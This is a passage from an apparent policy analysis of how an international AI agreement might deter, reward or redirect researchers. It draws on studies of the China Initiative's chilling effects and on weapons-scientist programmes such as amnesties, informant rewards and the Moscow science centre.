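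Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more, mostly because they feared legal trouble over a mistake on a form. The sample was not random, and Xie and colleagues warn that the survey probably exaggerates the harm, since frightened people were more likely to answer.

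Publication records show smaller but real effects. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examined investigations that the National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, began in the same year. After 2018, life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China published slightly fewer papers than similar scientists who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries, but citations of their work fell by about 10%. Several told interviewers that they had become reluctant to start new projects with people in China.

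Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, found that ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 8 to 11% less productive and 10% more likely to stop publishing. The changes began around 2016, before the China Initiative, and affected people with no professional ties to China, so prosecutions can explain only part of them. Flynn and colleagues think a general sense of hostility mattered more.

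An arrest can do lasting damage even without a conviction. Police arrested Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021. His laboratory closed and his research group broke up before prosecutors dropped all charges a year later. Nagin thinks informal punishment of this kind may explain why people fear arrest more than long sentences.

These studies measured lawful work, and none measured whether espionage fell. Much of the research the Initiative discouraged was work the United States wanted. A law against AI training could also discourage lawful research if researchers couldn't tell what it prohibited. The draft treaty clause in *Article IX* suggests monitoring the jobs and whereabouts of people who have worked on restricted AI research. That would help inspectors find a secret project, but it might also drive researchers to countries outside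 the agreement.

Most leading Chinese AI researchers in the United States have stayed so far. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 who worked there in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions six years later. Ten had moved to China, including Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. A few departures can therefore matter a great deal. More Chinese scientists in general are also returning. *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (Times Higher Education, 2026) cites a Stanford study that counted 31 ethnically Chinese scientists returning to China from abroad in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. Larger research budgets and better jobs in China helped attract them.

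### Would AI researchers be easier to deter?

AI researchers have more to lose abroad than most weapons scientists. They publish openly, attend foreign conferences and can move between companies. Lizzi Lee, a researcher at the Asia Society, told Times Higher Education that pay in Silicon Valley is often double or triple what Chinese technology companies offer. A researcher who risks arrest in every country that has joined an agreement gives up those jobs, and perhaps visits to family.

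There may also be few people with the skills a project needs. A note to *Article IX* cites David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a leading model. If he was right, deterring 30 of them would remove more than a fifth. But this was one manager's guess, and every company that trains a large model gives more people the necessary experience.

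A researcher who fears prison can help investigators without resigning. He may copy documents or talk to a foreign diplomat, as Pasechnik and Alibek eventually talked to Western governments. Before the project starts, the threat may most affect students choosing a career, because they haven't yet given up anything for the state.

The threat of prison can also make a researcher more dependent on the government he works for. Once indicted, he could be arrested on arrival if he left for a job in London or Singapore, so he has a strong reason to stay where he is safe and keep his employer happy. China and Russia do not extradite their citizens, and his government may claim immunity for him if another country arrests him. *How Legal Punishment Affects Crime* (2025) lists 13 ways punishment can affect offending, eight of which increase it.

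Fear of prosecution can also silence the people investigators most need to hear from. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran Iraq's centrifuge programme, had buried parts and drawings in his Baghdad garden. He offered them to the Americans in 2003, but US soldiers arrested him that June even though he was already talking to the CIA. They soon released him and he moved to the United States, but colleagues who heard about the arrest had good reason to keep quiet.

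### Amnesty, rewards and other jobs

Governments can give insiders a way out as well as a reason to be afraid.

| Measure | Whom it suits best | What the authorities gain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesty | People already involved who fear arrest | Testimony and hidden equipment | Others keep offending and wait for the next amnesty |
| Whistleblower reward | Accountants, shippers and technicians | Early warning | False or exaggerated reports |
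| Alternative job | Specialists with few other employers | Fewer recruits for forbidden work | A specialist takes the money and keeps his old job |

Amnesty works only if people expect a conviction without it. After apartheid, South Africa offered amnesty to people who fully disclosed political crimes. Wouter Basson, who had led the apartheid government's chemical and biological weapons programme, did not apply, and a judge acquitted him in 2002. An AI agreement could create more pressure by offering full immunity only to the first member of a project who comes forward, as American antitrust prosecutors do with price-fixing cartels. Each member would then worry that a colleague might go first. The draft in *Article IX* also asks governments to give researchers a secure way to report forbidden discoveries they make by accident.

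Rewards for informants address the main weakness in deterring brokers, which is the low chance of getting caught. Smuggling networks need people who see the false invoices but earn little from them. In 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay informants 10 to 30% of the fines their information produces. In a case as large as Seagate's $300 million settlement over hard drives, an informant could receive $30 million to $90 million, more than most sales assistants could earn by staying silent. A state project would produce no fine to share, so the members of an agreement would need a fund to pay informants. They would also have to get the informant and his family out of the country, because he could be executed. Shahram Amiri, an Iranian nuclear scientist who went to the United States in 2009 and returned to Iran a year later, was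 hanged in 2016.

Offering weapons scientists alternative jobs has the longest record. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid tens of thousands of former weapons scientists to do civilian research. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber later surveyed 602 Russian scientists and found that about a fifth would consider working in countries such as Iran or North Korea, but that those who had received Western grants were less willing. The grants may not fully explain the difference, since scientists who already liked the West may have been more likely to apply. Russia left the centre in 2015, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* notes continuing concern that other countries could recruit former Soviet weapons scientists.

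The same approach would cost far more per person in AI. Russian scientists in the 1990s were so poorly paid that a modest grant could keep a laboratory going, while a leading AI researcher can earn millions of dollars a year. Paying 150 people $5 million each would cost $750 million a year, more than the $450 million that BIS requested for its entire 2027 budget, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. Governments could reduce the cost by offering lawful research that interests these people, such as medical AI or safety testing, with enough computing power to do it well. But a researcher whose main goal is to build the most capable model possible would have to give that up, and a government outside the agreement could still offer him the chance to do it.
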